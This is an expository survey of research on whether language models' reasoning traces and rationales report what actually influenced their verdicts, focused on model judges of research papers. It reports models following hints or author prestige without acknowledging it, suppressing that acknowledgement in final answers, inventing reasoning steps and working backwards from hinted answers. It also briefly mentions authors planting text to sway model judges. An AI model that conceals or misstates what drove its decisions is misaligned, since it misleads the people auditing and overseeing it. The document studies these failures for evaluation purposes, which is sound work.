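The idea behind these studies comes from earlier research on reasoning traces. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one condition, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

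*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated the exercise on models that write long reasoning traces. The researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions, including a user's suggested answer and what looked like a leaked answer key. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a trace's length is not evidence that it reports what influenced the answer.

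A later study found higher rates of acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size predicted them poorly. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model.

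That gap is not good evidence of progress. Young used more explicit hints, and suggests that a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to DeepSeek-R1 may also explain the difference. The definition can matter a great deal. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct, which is fairly similar to a prestigious name on a paper. A scoring method that began by searching for words like "professor" put acknowledgement of this hint at 97.3%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the trace had actually depended on the hint, the figure was 53.9%. Many traces seem to have mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

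The same study has a more worrying result for anyone who reads only the final reply. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the models were told only to select one answer, so some replies may have left out the hint because they gave few reasons of any kind. A judge that has to write a rationale might disclose more. Still, when the trace is available, it is worth reading as well as the rationale.

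The widest recent comparison is *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), which reports experiments that automated software from the AI safety group Redwood Research ran on 30 models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) Anthropic had written that its newer models used hints too rarely for such tests to still work. In the experiments, every Claude model tested, up to Claude Fable 5, still followed hints, though newer models did so less than older ones.

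In these results, models have not clearly become better at acknowledging hints. The open-weight models were the most likely to mention the hints they followed. Among OpenAI's models, acknowledgement got worse. GPT-5 was fairly open about hints, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned them and followed wrong hints more than most models in the test. Many recent closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full trace.

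The choice of scorer also affects these numbers. Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts. With Claude 3 Opus as the scorer, the Redwood report came close to Anthropic's published figure for DeepSeek-R1, though it could not reproduce how often the model followed wrong hints. A trend across years is therefore unreliable unless the same scorer is used for all the transcripts.

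All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap came from chance. When asked again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 15% of the questions it had got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%, so some of the hints that models seemed to use without acknowledging had no effect. After the experimenters dropped every question that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the median gap was still 19 points. A tester who swaps labels on papers faces the same problem, and should run the judge several times with the label unchanged to see how often its verdict changes anyway.

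### Influences that arrive through a search

In most of these experiments, the hint was in the user's message. A model judging research may also look things up, for example by opening an author's web page and inferring that the author is well known. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using cues about the user's own preferences, such as political leanings. Sometimes a summary stated the preference outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history. The summary, emails or history appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is a request that a model sends to other software.

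Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer matched the preference, and how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. The two rates combine as follows:

unrecorded following = following rate × (1 − recording rate)

If half of the answers match the preference and the traces record the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) match it with no record of the decision. This percentage is more informative than the cue acknowledgement rate because it leaves out cases where the model ignored the cue. It can still include answers that matched the preference for other reasons. To reduce the number of these, the researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm stance without the cue.

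All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. If models that judge research behave the same way, they would be least likely to disclose an author's reputation in the trace when they had inferred it from information they looked up.

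Instructing models to name the source of each piece of information, and to say how it had shaped the answer, did not reliably fix the problem. With this instruction, the gap in how often models followed cues without recording them narrowed for seven models but widened for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without recording them.

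### Looking for influences nobody suspected

A label swap tests for one suspected influence at a time. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues examined all the main concepts in a question. A second model lists the concepts, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version repeatedly, which gives an estimate of each concept's real effect on the answer. The researchers also record how often the model's explanations imply that each concept had an effect. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated effects and these frequencies.

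Suppose this method is applied to the back pain abstract and finds that changing the sentence about random assignment has an effect of 0.10 on the label, removing the registry number 0.60, and changing the sample size 0.05. Suppose also that the explanations cite random assignment 90% of the time, the registry number never, and the sample size 20% of the time. The correlation is about −0.6, which means that the explanations tend to cite details with less effect on the label more often. Unlike the cue acknowledgement rate, this measure also penalises a judge for citing something that had no effect, as Gemma and Qwen did with ethnicity.

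Matton and colleagues found that some model explanations hid how people's identities had influenced answers to questions designed to reveal social bias. Some explanations of answers to medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates both the search for possible biases and the tests for them. Its software has a language model read a set of applications and propose features that might sway decisions about them. It then tests each feature by creating versions of the applications with and without it, starting with a small sample and moving to larger ones, and drops features that look unpromising. The software reports a feature if adding or removing it changes decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning for those decisions rarely cites it as a justification.

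Across six models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the software found known gender and race biases. It also found some biases that earlier work had missed, such as effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. Similar software could search for hidden influences on the screening of abstracts, where nobody has a complete list of what to test. But it can find only the features that its own model proposes, and testing hundreds of them makes false positives likely unless the statistics correct for the number of tests.

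### Names and universities on papers

Several experiments have shown models the same paper under different authors' names. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested the most models, using nine to review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

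Every model favoured the highly ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 7.4%. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 15.3% and 6.2%. Career stage and publication record also affected the ratings. A profile that listed 100 top-tier publications often got a higher rating than one with none, and the reverse was rare. The effects of gender were smaller and differed between models.

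A tie can hide a preference. A model that gives a paper a 6 may have assigned some probability to 5 and some to 7, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average, or "soft", rating:

soft rating = Σ *r* × *p*(*r*), where *r* runs over the ratings from 1 to 10

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same whole-number rating to accepted papers in 97.2% of comparisons. Its soft ratings were higher for the stronger university in 56.8% of them and for the weaker one in 27.7%. These percentages show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size, because even a difference of 0.01 counts as favouring a university.

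These preferences could change some decisions. Adding a highly ranked university to a version that named no author moved 16.7% of rejected papers above Gemini's threshold for acceptance, while adding a lower-ranked university moved 10.3%. The university's ranking therefore explains only about 6 percentage points of the changes. The rest came from adding any author at all, or from unstable ratings.

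The study is also one of the few to examine how the reviews mention affiliation. Gemini's reviews often listed a lower-ranked university as a concern, and one said that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". None of them mentioned a highly ranked university. A reader of Gemini's reviews could therefore notice some of the penalties but none of the advantages.

When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, reviewed a paper with an author from Dong A University in Vietnam, it wrote that it did not recognise the university as a top institution, added that this "shouldn't bias the review", and rated the paper 6. It rated the same paper 7 with an author from MIT. One pair of ratings can't prove that the university made the difference, but a model's promise to ignore something is not enough evidence that it did. Macharla Vasu and colleagues give such examples without counting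 them, so their study doesn't measure how often models acknowledge these cues.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects when GPT-4o mini assessed ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The researchers combined 40 invented names with Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious universities nearby, and collected 402,500 responses. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference the paper calls fragile. Published papers are a mild test, since few are close to rejection.

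Howell and colleagues asked for the score, the comments and the recommendation in separate prompts, so the comments were not a rationale for the score. They analysed how many comments the model wrote but did not test whether the comments mentioned the university.

Models show the same preference when they rate economics papers. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, 2025) varied the listed authors on 330 papers and found that models rated papers attributed to prominent male authors and elite institutions higher than the same papers without names. Journal names could have a similar effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) sets up a test by attaching citations to claims and varying the journal's prestige and the authors' surnames.

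Removing the names doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4o mini identified who really wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers from the text alone, without internet access, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which scores varied with the first author's country even though the model wasn't given it. Such correlations may partly reflect real differences between papers, and they could also come from topic or style, which can't be removed. Authors can also plant text in a paper to sway a model judge, and that influence may not appear in the rationale either.

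The experiments on research papers provide good evidence that names and universities affect verdicts, but only anecdotes about whether the rationales mention this influence. Nobody seems to have counted both the effect and the mentions for papers, as the two studies of stories and answers did. This would not be hard to do, because the reviews from the affiliation experiments already contain the text needed for the count.

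### When leaving something out makes a rationale misleading

A defender of rationales can fairly reply that no explanation lists every influence. Suppose a judge gives a paper 82 out of 100, citing careful experiments and weak statistics, but would have given it 83 with a more famous university on the title page. The stated reasons may account for nearly all of the score, and the rationale is still a good guide to how the judge would treat a paper with better statistics. The rationale is faithful enough for most purposes if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold.

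That reply is persuasive for an effect of roughly 1%, the size Howell and colleagues found. It is much weaker when the label decides the outcome. If a judge prefers text A when it has the newer date and text B when the dates are swapped, the date decided the verdict, even if other factors contributed. Sometimes the two rationales contradict each other, with the first calling A clearer and the second calling B clearer, so at least one of them is inaccurate as well as unfaithful.

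The case is harder when the first rationale calls A clearer and the second calls B more complete, because both statements may be true. The date determined which one the judge treated as more important, but a reader who sees only one rationale will find nothing in it to object to.

Small influences can also matter in an audit because they all push in the same direction. If the half-percentage-point rise in rejections that Howell and colleagues estimated is real, a judge that screened 10,000 similar papers would recommend rejecting about 50 more if they came from less prestigious universities than if they came from Harvard or Stanford. Each rationale might reasonably explain its own verdict, and an auditor who read all 10,000 would probably not notice the difference.

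## Whether models know why they reached a verdict

A rationale can be useful even if it leaves out an influence or comes with an edit that fails to flip the verdict. Suppose a model marks a trial down and gives its small sample as the reason. If the model also marks down other small trials, a reader has learned something from the rationale that they couldn't have learned from the score alone. The best argument for self-explanations is that they are useful in this way, which researchers can now measure. Whether the model knows why it marked the trial down is a harder question, and researchers have had to look inside the models to make progress on it.

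### Predicting the next verdict

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's verdicts on other inputs. The tester shows the observer a document with the model's verdict on it, then a similar document, and asks the observer to predict the model's verdict on the second. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation of its first verdict and once with it. The tester then runs the model on the second document to see which predictions were right. The observers are usually other language models, because each test needs thousands of predictions.

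Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine the two accuracies into one number:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised simulatability gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose an observer correctly predicts 80 of 100 verdicts without explanations and 86 with them, a gain of 6 percentage points. The explanations reduced the observer's errors from 20 to 14, so the normalised gain is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. A negative figure would mean that the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

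Harry Mayne also led the 2025 study in which models failed to find the smallest edits that would change their verdicts. The new study's findings are more favourable. It covers 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026. In six of its seven tasks, the models read short descriptions of people and predicted whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer would recur, whether an employee would quit, whether a person earned over $50,000, or how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out. The seventh used moral dilemmas about whether a vehicle should swerve. For the descriptions of people, the second case was always a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Earlier tests had often used artificial edits, and when the researchers tried one such method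 on the breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the five observer models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The task mattered more, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. The study included no research documents, and it's hard to guess which of these tasks judging them would resemble. Spotting a randomised trial may be more like the diabetes task, and deciding whether a paper is important may be more like the dilemmas.

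Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from their explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that faithfulness tests tend to treat a single run as definitive, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a judge labels an abstract "randomised trial" in eight runs out of ten, even an observer who understands the judge perfectly will be wrong a fifth of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by running two models repeatedly. A perfect observer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

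### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
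|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than explanations borrowed from other models, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider cannot get from its inputs and outputs. A reasoning trace could supply some of that information, but the Gemma models write no trace and still showed a small advantage.

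The table also shows that between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Observers apparently learned mostly how a capable model would reasonably decide the case, which a different capable model could also tell them. Self-knowledge made a real but small contribution to the benefit.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in a summary on the forum LessWrong that even that part may come from facts models picked up about themselves during training, rather than from introspection. Similarly, a person who knows from experience that they mark harshly can predict their own marks without observing how they decide each one.

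Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. An explanation counted as "highly misleading" if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models listed in the study. In one dilemma, four men would die if the vehicle continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

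Most of the misleading explanations seem to have arisen because the models had trouble describing how they used some of the most relevant facts, rather than from a hidden social bias like the one that example suggests. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had no effect on the rate. A model judging research might similarly misdescribe how it weighs sample size or blinding.

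### A good prediction from the wrong cause

An explanation can predict verdicts well without describing what produced them. For example, a judge might label abstracts "randomised trial" because of a registry number but always cite the sentence about random assignment. If the number and the sentence are either both present or both absent in 95 of 100 related abstracts, an observer who believes the rationale will predict 95 labels correctly. If the observer would have predicted 80 without it, the normalised gain is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Although the rationale names the wrong cause, this gain is about twice what the best model in the study achieved across all the tasks.

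The other five abstracts would expose the error, but only if the tester included enough of them. Drawing the second case from real records makes the test more realistic but preserves the correlations that let a wrong explanation pass. Limiting the changes to two features helps with tables of patient data, but two real abstracts differ in hundreds of ways.

Mayne and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it helped to produce the answer. It is explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes the reasoning process, whether or not it helped to produce the answer. They argue that explanatory faithfulness should be judged independently of causal faithfulness. As models improve, they will do more of their reasoning within a single run of the network, before writing anything, so fewer explanations will help to produce the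 answers they explain. A test that required causation would reject accurate explanations that played no part in producing the answer.

This seems right, and it matters for model judges, many of which write the rationale after the verdict. But it doesn't solve the problem in the registry example, where the rationale neither produced the label nor described what did. Simulatability is evidence for explanatory faithfulness, and how strong that evidence is depends on how well the chosen cases distinguish the stated reason from other possible reasons.

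The researchers also justify their measure by saying that tests with misleading hints no longer work, because the strongest models ignore the hints. In Redwood Research's experiments, Claude models up to Fable 5 still followed such hints, so this claim looks overstated. Simulatability still has the advantage that the tester doesn't need to trick the model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers have compared a model's account of how it reached one very simple verdict, the sum of 36 and 59, with what happened inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which change from layer to layer of the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed these activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added the two numbers.

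Researchers found that a model added two numbers using two parallel computations. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached this answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

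Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The two skills developed separately, and nothing forced them to match. The same may be true of a model that labels abstracts and justifies its labels.

The schoolbook explanation would not mislead anyone about other sums, because both methods give the same totals. It also wouldn't help, since an observer could predict those totals without it. It is false only about how the model got the answer, which a test based on prediction could not detect.

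The same research also found a faithful explanation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing steps that would lead to that answer. The same model can therefore give both true and false accounts of its reasoning, with written steps that look equally good.

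The method behind these findings captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it can't strictly rule out that the model did some carrying in the part it missed. Understanding the result took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could use the method to check a model's explanation of its verdict on an 8,000-word paper.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

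Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the need for a full trace by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it. For a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result, which roughly represents the concept, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

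Nothing in the text mentioned dust, so the model could not find the answer by reading. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word, so it could not infer the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result.

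Failures were more common than successes, and some were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful replies often added details, such as how intense or unnatural the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up. Performance depended on the explanation in the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

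*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's denials can be misleading as well. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection. That signal faded in the last layers before the output. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

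The model could also partly tell which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfectly identifying nine equally common concepts would require about 3.2 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that this rules out generic noise as the explanation.

### Does the model detect the injection, or just something odd?

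Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are less convinced by Lindsey's experiment. In every trial with an injection, the model was also in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have given the same yes-or-no answers as one that could detect changes to its activations.

To test whether models could tell an injection from a strange prompt, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did about as well as chance and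 favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither".

Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection is weak evidence that models can introspect, though they do not conclude that models can't. They compare such detection to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold. The rule would often be right, but nobody would say that it understood its own state. However, they tested open models and did not have access to the Claude models that Lindsey used.

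Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study that seemed to show models know their own tendencies. In that study, models had predicted how strongly they would rely on a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false statement in the prompt that it was Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only two of the names involved and had no access to the model's later processing. It predicted the models' behaviour at least as well as the models did. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right about reliance on the remembered fact 57% of the time, and the model 48%. A model judge that correctly describes its own habits might likewise be working from the abstract alone, as any well-informed outsider could.

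Even if all the detections were genuine, they would show only that a model can sometimes report a strong, artificial disturbance after being told to look for one. A well-known university on a title page is an ordinary part of the input, and the judge would have to report how much it had influenced the verdict compared with everything else in the paper. None of the injection experiments tested whether a model can do that.

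### Training models to give better accounts

Models may explain their verdicts better if developers train them to. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. They could not have guessed random weights from common sense, so they had learned something about themselves. However, they may have been recalling stored knowledge of their criteria without observing any particular decision. Such knowledge would help an auditor learn a judge's general criteria, but it would be less useful for finding out what went wrong in the judgement of one paper.

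Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned simulatability into a training method. They ran a model on a question with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and again without it. A second model read the reasoning trace from the run with the hint and predicted what the first model would answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace until the second model predicted correctly, and training favoured the rewritten version over the original. A trace that blamed the hint when it had made no difference would also mislead the second model, so training did not reward falsely blaming the hint.

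On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training let an observer identify 87% of hint-driven answers from the trace, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Just telling a model how the researchers would test it helped much less. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggested that the answer was no. The user's opinion still decided the trained model's answer, but the trace now showed this. The model first wrote that most people would find it unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

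When the second question was a general variation on the first, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, prediction improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets that Hase and Potts report, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative traces. Training on hints did not help with these general variations, or vice versa. The models' accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

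The method also barely worked for hints against an answer. On a scale that combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate, scores rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. A developer could use this method to train a judge to report when a university's name had affected its rating. If the same pattern held, the judge would learn to report when a famous name had raised a paper's rating, but not when an obscure one had lowered it.

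In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what particular patterns in their activations respond to, to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the activations, and to predict whether removing part of the input would change the answer. An auditor could use the last ability directly, by asking a judge whether it would have given the same label without the registry number.

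On the first task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for how well its descriptions matched reference ones. The best of several attempts without training scored only 40.1, so the ability had to be taught. Qwen3 8B, trained to describe the same Llama model, scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. These results fit the idea of privileged access, but models closely related to the target did just as well as the target itself, scoring about 77. Llama 3.1 70B also improved to 74.1 when it was first trained to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Having similar internals may help more than being the same model.

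Also, in a sense, none of these models explained itself. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged, so the explainer was no longer exactly the model it described. This may be an advantage in practice, because a separate explainer can be tested and improved without changing the judge's verdicts.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to prefer explanations that draw on the same words as the answer. They collected about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models, then ranked the words in each question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation. On commonsense questions, the two rankings for the larger model had an average correlation of only 0.18. Choosing the closest match from five explanations for each answer raised this to 0.32,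 while choosing the worst match lowered it to 0.05. A model asked several times to explain a verdict may therefore give some explanations that reflect what influenced it much better than others.

Training improved the match, including on new subjects. But the improvement did not carry over to a different method of computing influence, so some of it was probably specific to the measure. Another weakness of the measure is that a word can influence an explanation without being cited in it as a reason. The match was about as good for wrong answers as for right ones, which agrees with what Teofili and colleagues found for Llama. An auditor therefore could not use the match to pick out the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

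### Reading the judge's internal signals

An auditor can pick out likely errors more easily by ignoring a model's explanation and reading its activations. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions with a YES or NO. For each solution, they recorded the probability the model gave to YES as a measure of its confidence. They also trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier that reads some of the model's activations just before the verdict and predicts whether the solution is correct.

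The researchers then ranked the same solutions by each score and calculated how many errors a reviewer would catch by checking the lowest-ranked 5%. The probe's ranking caught a larger share of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on a set of 1,319 school maths problems, about 80 of which it had got wrong. A reviewer checking 66 solutions would have caught about 39 errors with the probe's ranking (a precision of about 59%) and 21 with the judge's own confidence (32%).

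The judge's activations evidently held information about errors that its verdict did not express. But the probe had to learn from thousands of solutions with known answers. When the researchers trained it on one set of maths problems and used it on another, the judge's own confidence gave a better overall ranking than the probe did in five of six cases. The precision of the models' weights and the permitted length of their solutions also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause. An auditor would still have to retrain or at least recheck the probe for each new kind of paper, and known answers are scarce in most of the literature.

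It is also unclear whether the probe detects correctness or the judge's belief about correctness. The judge usually believes that correct solutions are correct, so a probe trained on correctness may have learned to detect either. Gulati and Wunder say that they cannot distinguish the two with their data. The difference would matter most for a flawed paper that the judge sincerely rates as sound, because a probe that detects belief would pass it too. When the probe ranks a paper as suspect, it gives no reason, so the reviewer still has to find the error.

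## Whether a written assessment accounts for its score

Many judges of research write a page or more on a paper's strengths and weaknesses, sometimes with a score for each criterion, and then give an overall score. Readers tend to assume that the overall score is based on the written assessment. Researchers can test this assumption by supplying a different score and seeing whether the review changes, or by checking whether the criterion scores predict the overall score.

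### Model scores on a national quality scale

Much of this work uses the scale of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels rate universities' research for originality, significance and rigour. Four stars mean world-leading, three internationally excellent, two recognised internationally, and one recognised nationally.

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has led much of the work on whether models can apply this scale. His *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (2026) tests three OpenAI models, including GPT-5 mini, across the whole of science. In such studies, model scores for journal articles correlate positively with expert scores in every field, but the strength of the correlation varies a lot. Thelwall and Mohammadi's *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles*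 (2026) tested downloadable models on 2,780 medical, health and life science papers. Many of the models matched the moderate correlations of earlier studies, and reasoning models had no clear advantage.

Correlations for other documents vary widely. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reported correlations that were typically between 0.65 and 0.80 for departments' accounts of their research environment. In *Scoring structured academic documents with large language models*, Thelwall, Kousha and He reported a best correlation of 0.37 for case studies of research impact. For grant applications, the best model in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) averaged 0.26 over four funding calls.

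These figures are hard to compare. The REF destroys the scores of individual articles, so most studies compare a model's score for an article with the average for the department that submitted it. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) points out that this weakens the correlation. Environment scores are given to whole departments, so they don't have this problem.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each score 58 information science articles 30 times. A Sheffield department had already rated the articles privately. The models' scores generally had a moderate correlation with the department's ratings, and the models did about as well with only the title and abstract as with the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were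 guessing the score rather than evaluating the paper. If so, the detailed comments on method in a full-text review probably add little to the score's accuracy.

The reviews looked like justifications, often explaining in the REF's own phrases that a paper was "internationally excellent" but fell short of "world-leading". But when Gemini read the papers as PDFs, it gave a score of 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 reviews, whatever strengths and weaknesses it listed. One GPT-4o review suggested several ways to strengthen a paper it had given the top score.

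GPT-4o's repeated reviews of the same paper were also nearly identical in meaning, with average similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical, but their scores sometimes differed. The similarity measure is crude, because any two reviews of one paper share most of their content, and a single sentence could explain the difference in score. Still, if nearly the same review can come with a 3 or a 4, a reader can't learn much from it about why the paper got that score.

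### Supplying the score

The most direct experiment on how a score affects the written assessment dates from September 2026. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) used 98 papers and other outputs in the allied health professions that a university was assessing internally. Two to four specialists had reviewed each output and scored it from 1 to 4. Preiss and Yang rounded the average to get a reference score, then had three models review every output with and without that score in the prompt.

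The models' scores were more accurate in every reported setting when the models were given the experts' score. Llama 3.1 405B matched the experts on 84% of papers with that score and 64% without it. Preiss and Yang looked most closely at the reviews by Llama 3.1 8B, which improved only from 49% to 55% in the setting they chose for that analysis.

In another check, Preiss and Yang supplied the models with each score from 1 to 4 in turn. The final score matched the supplied one in only 31.89% of cases, so they reasonably conclude that the models did not simply copy it. The supplied score also seems to have had only a weak effect, since a model that ignored it and always gave a paper the same score would match it in 25% of cases.

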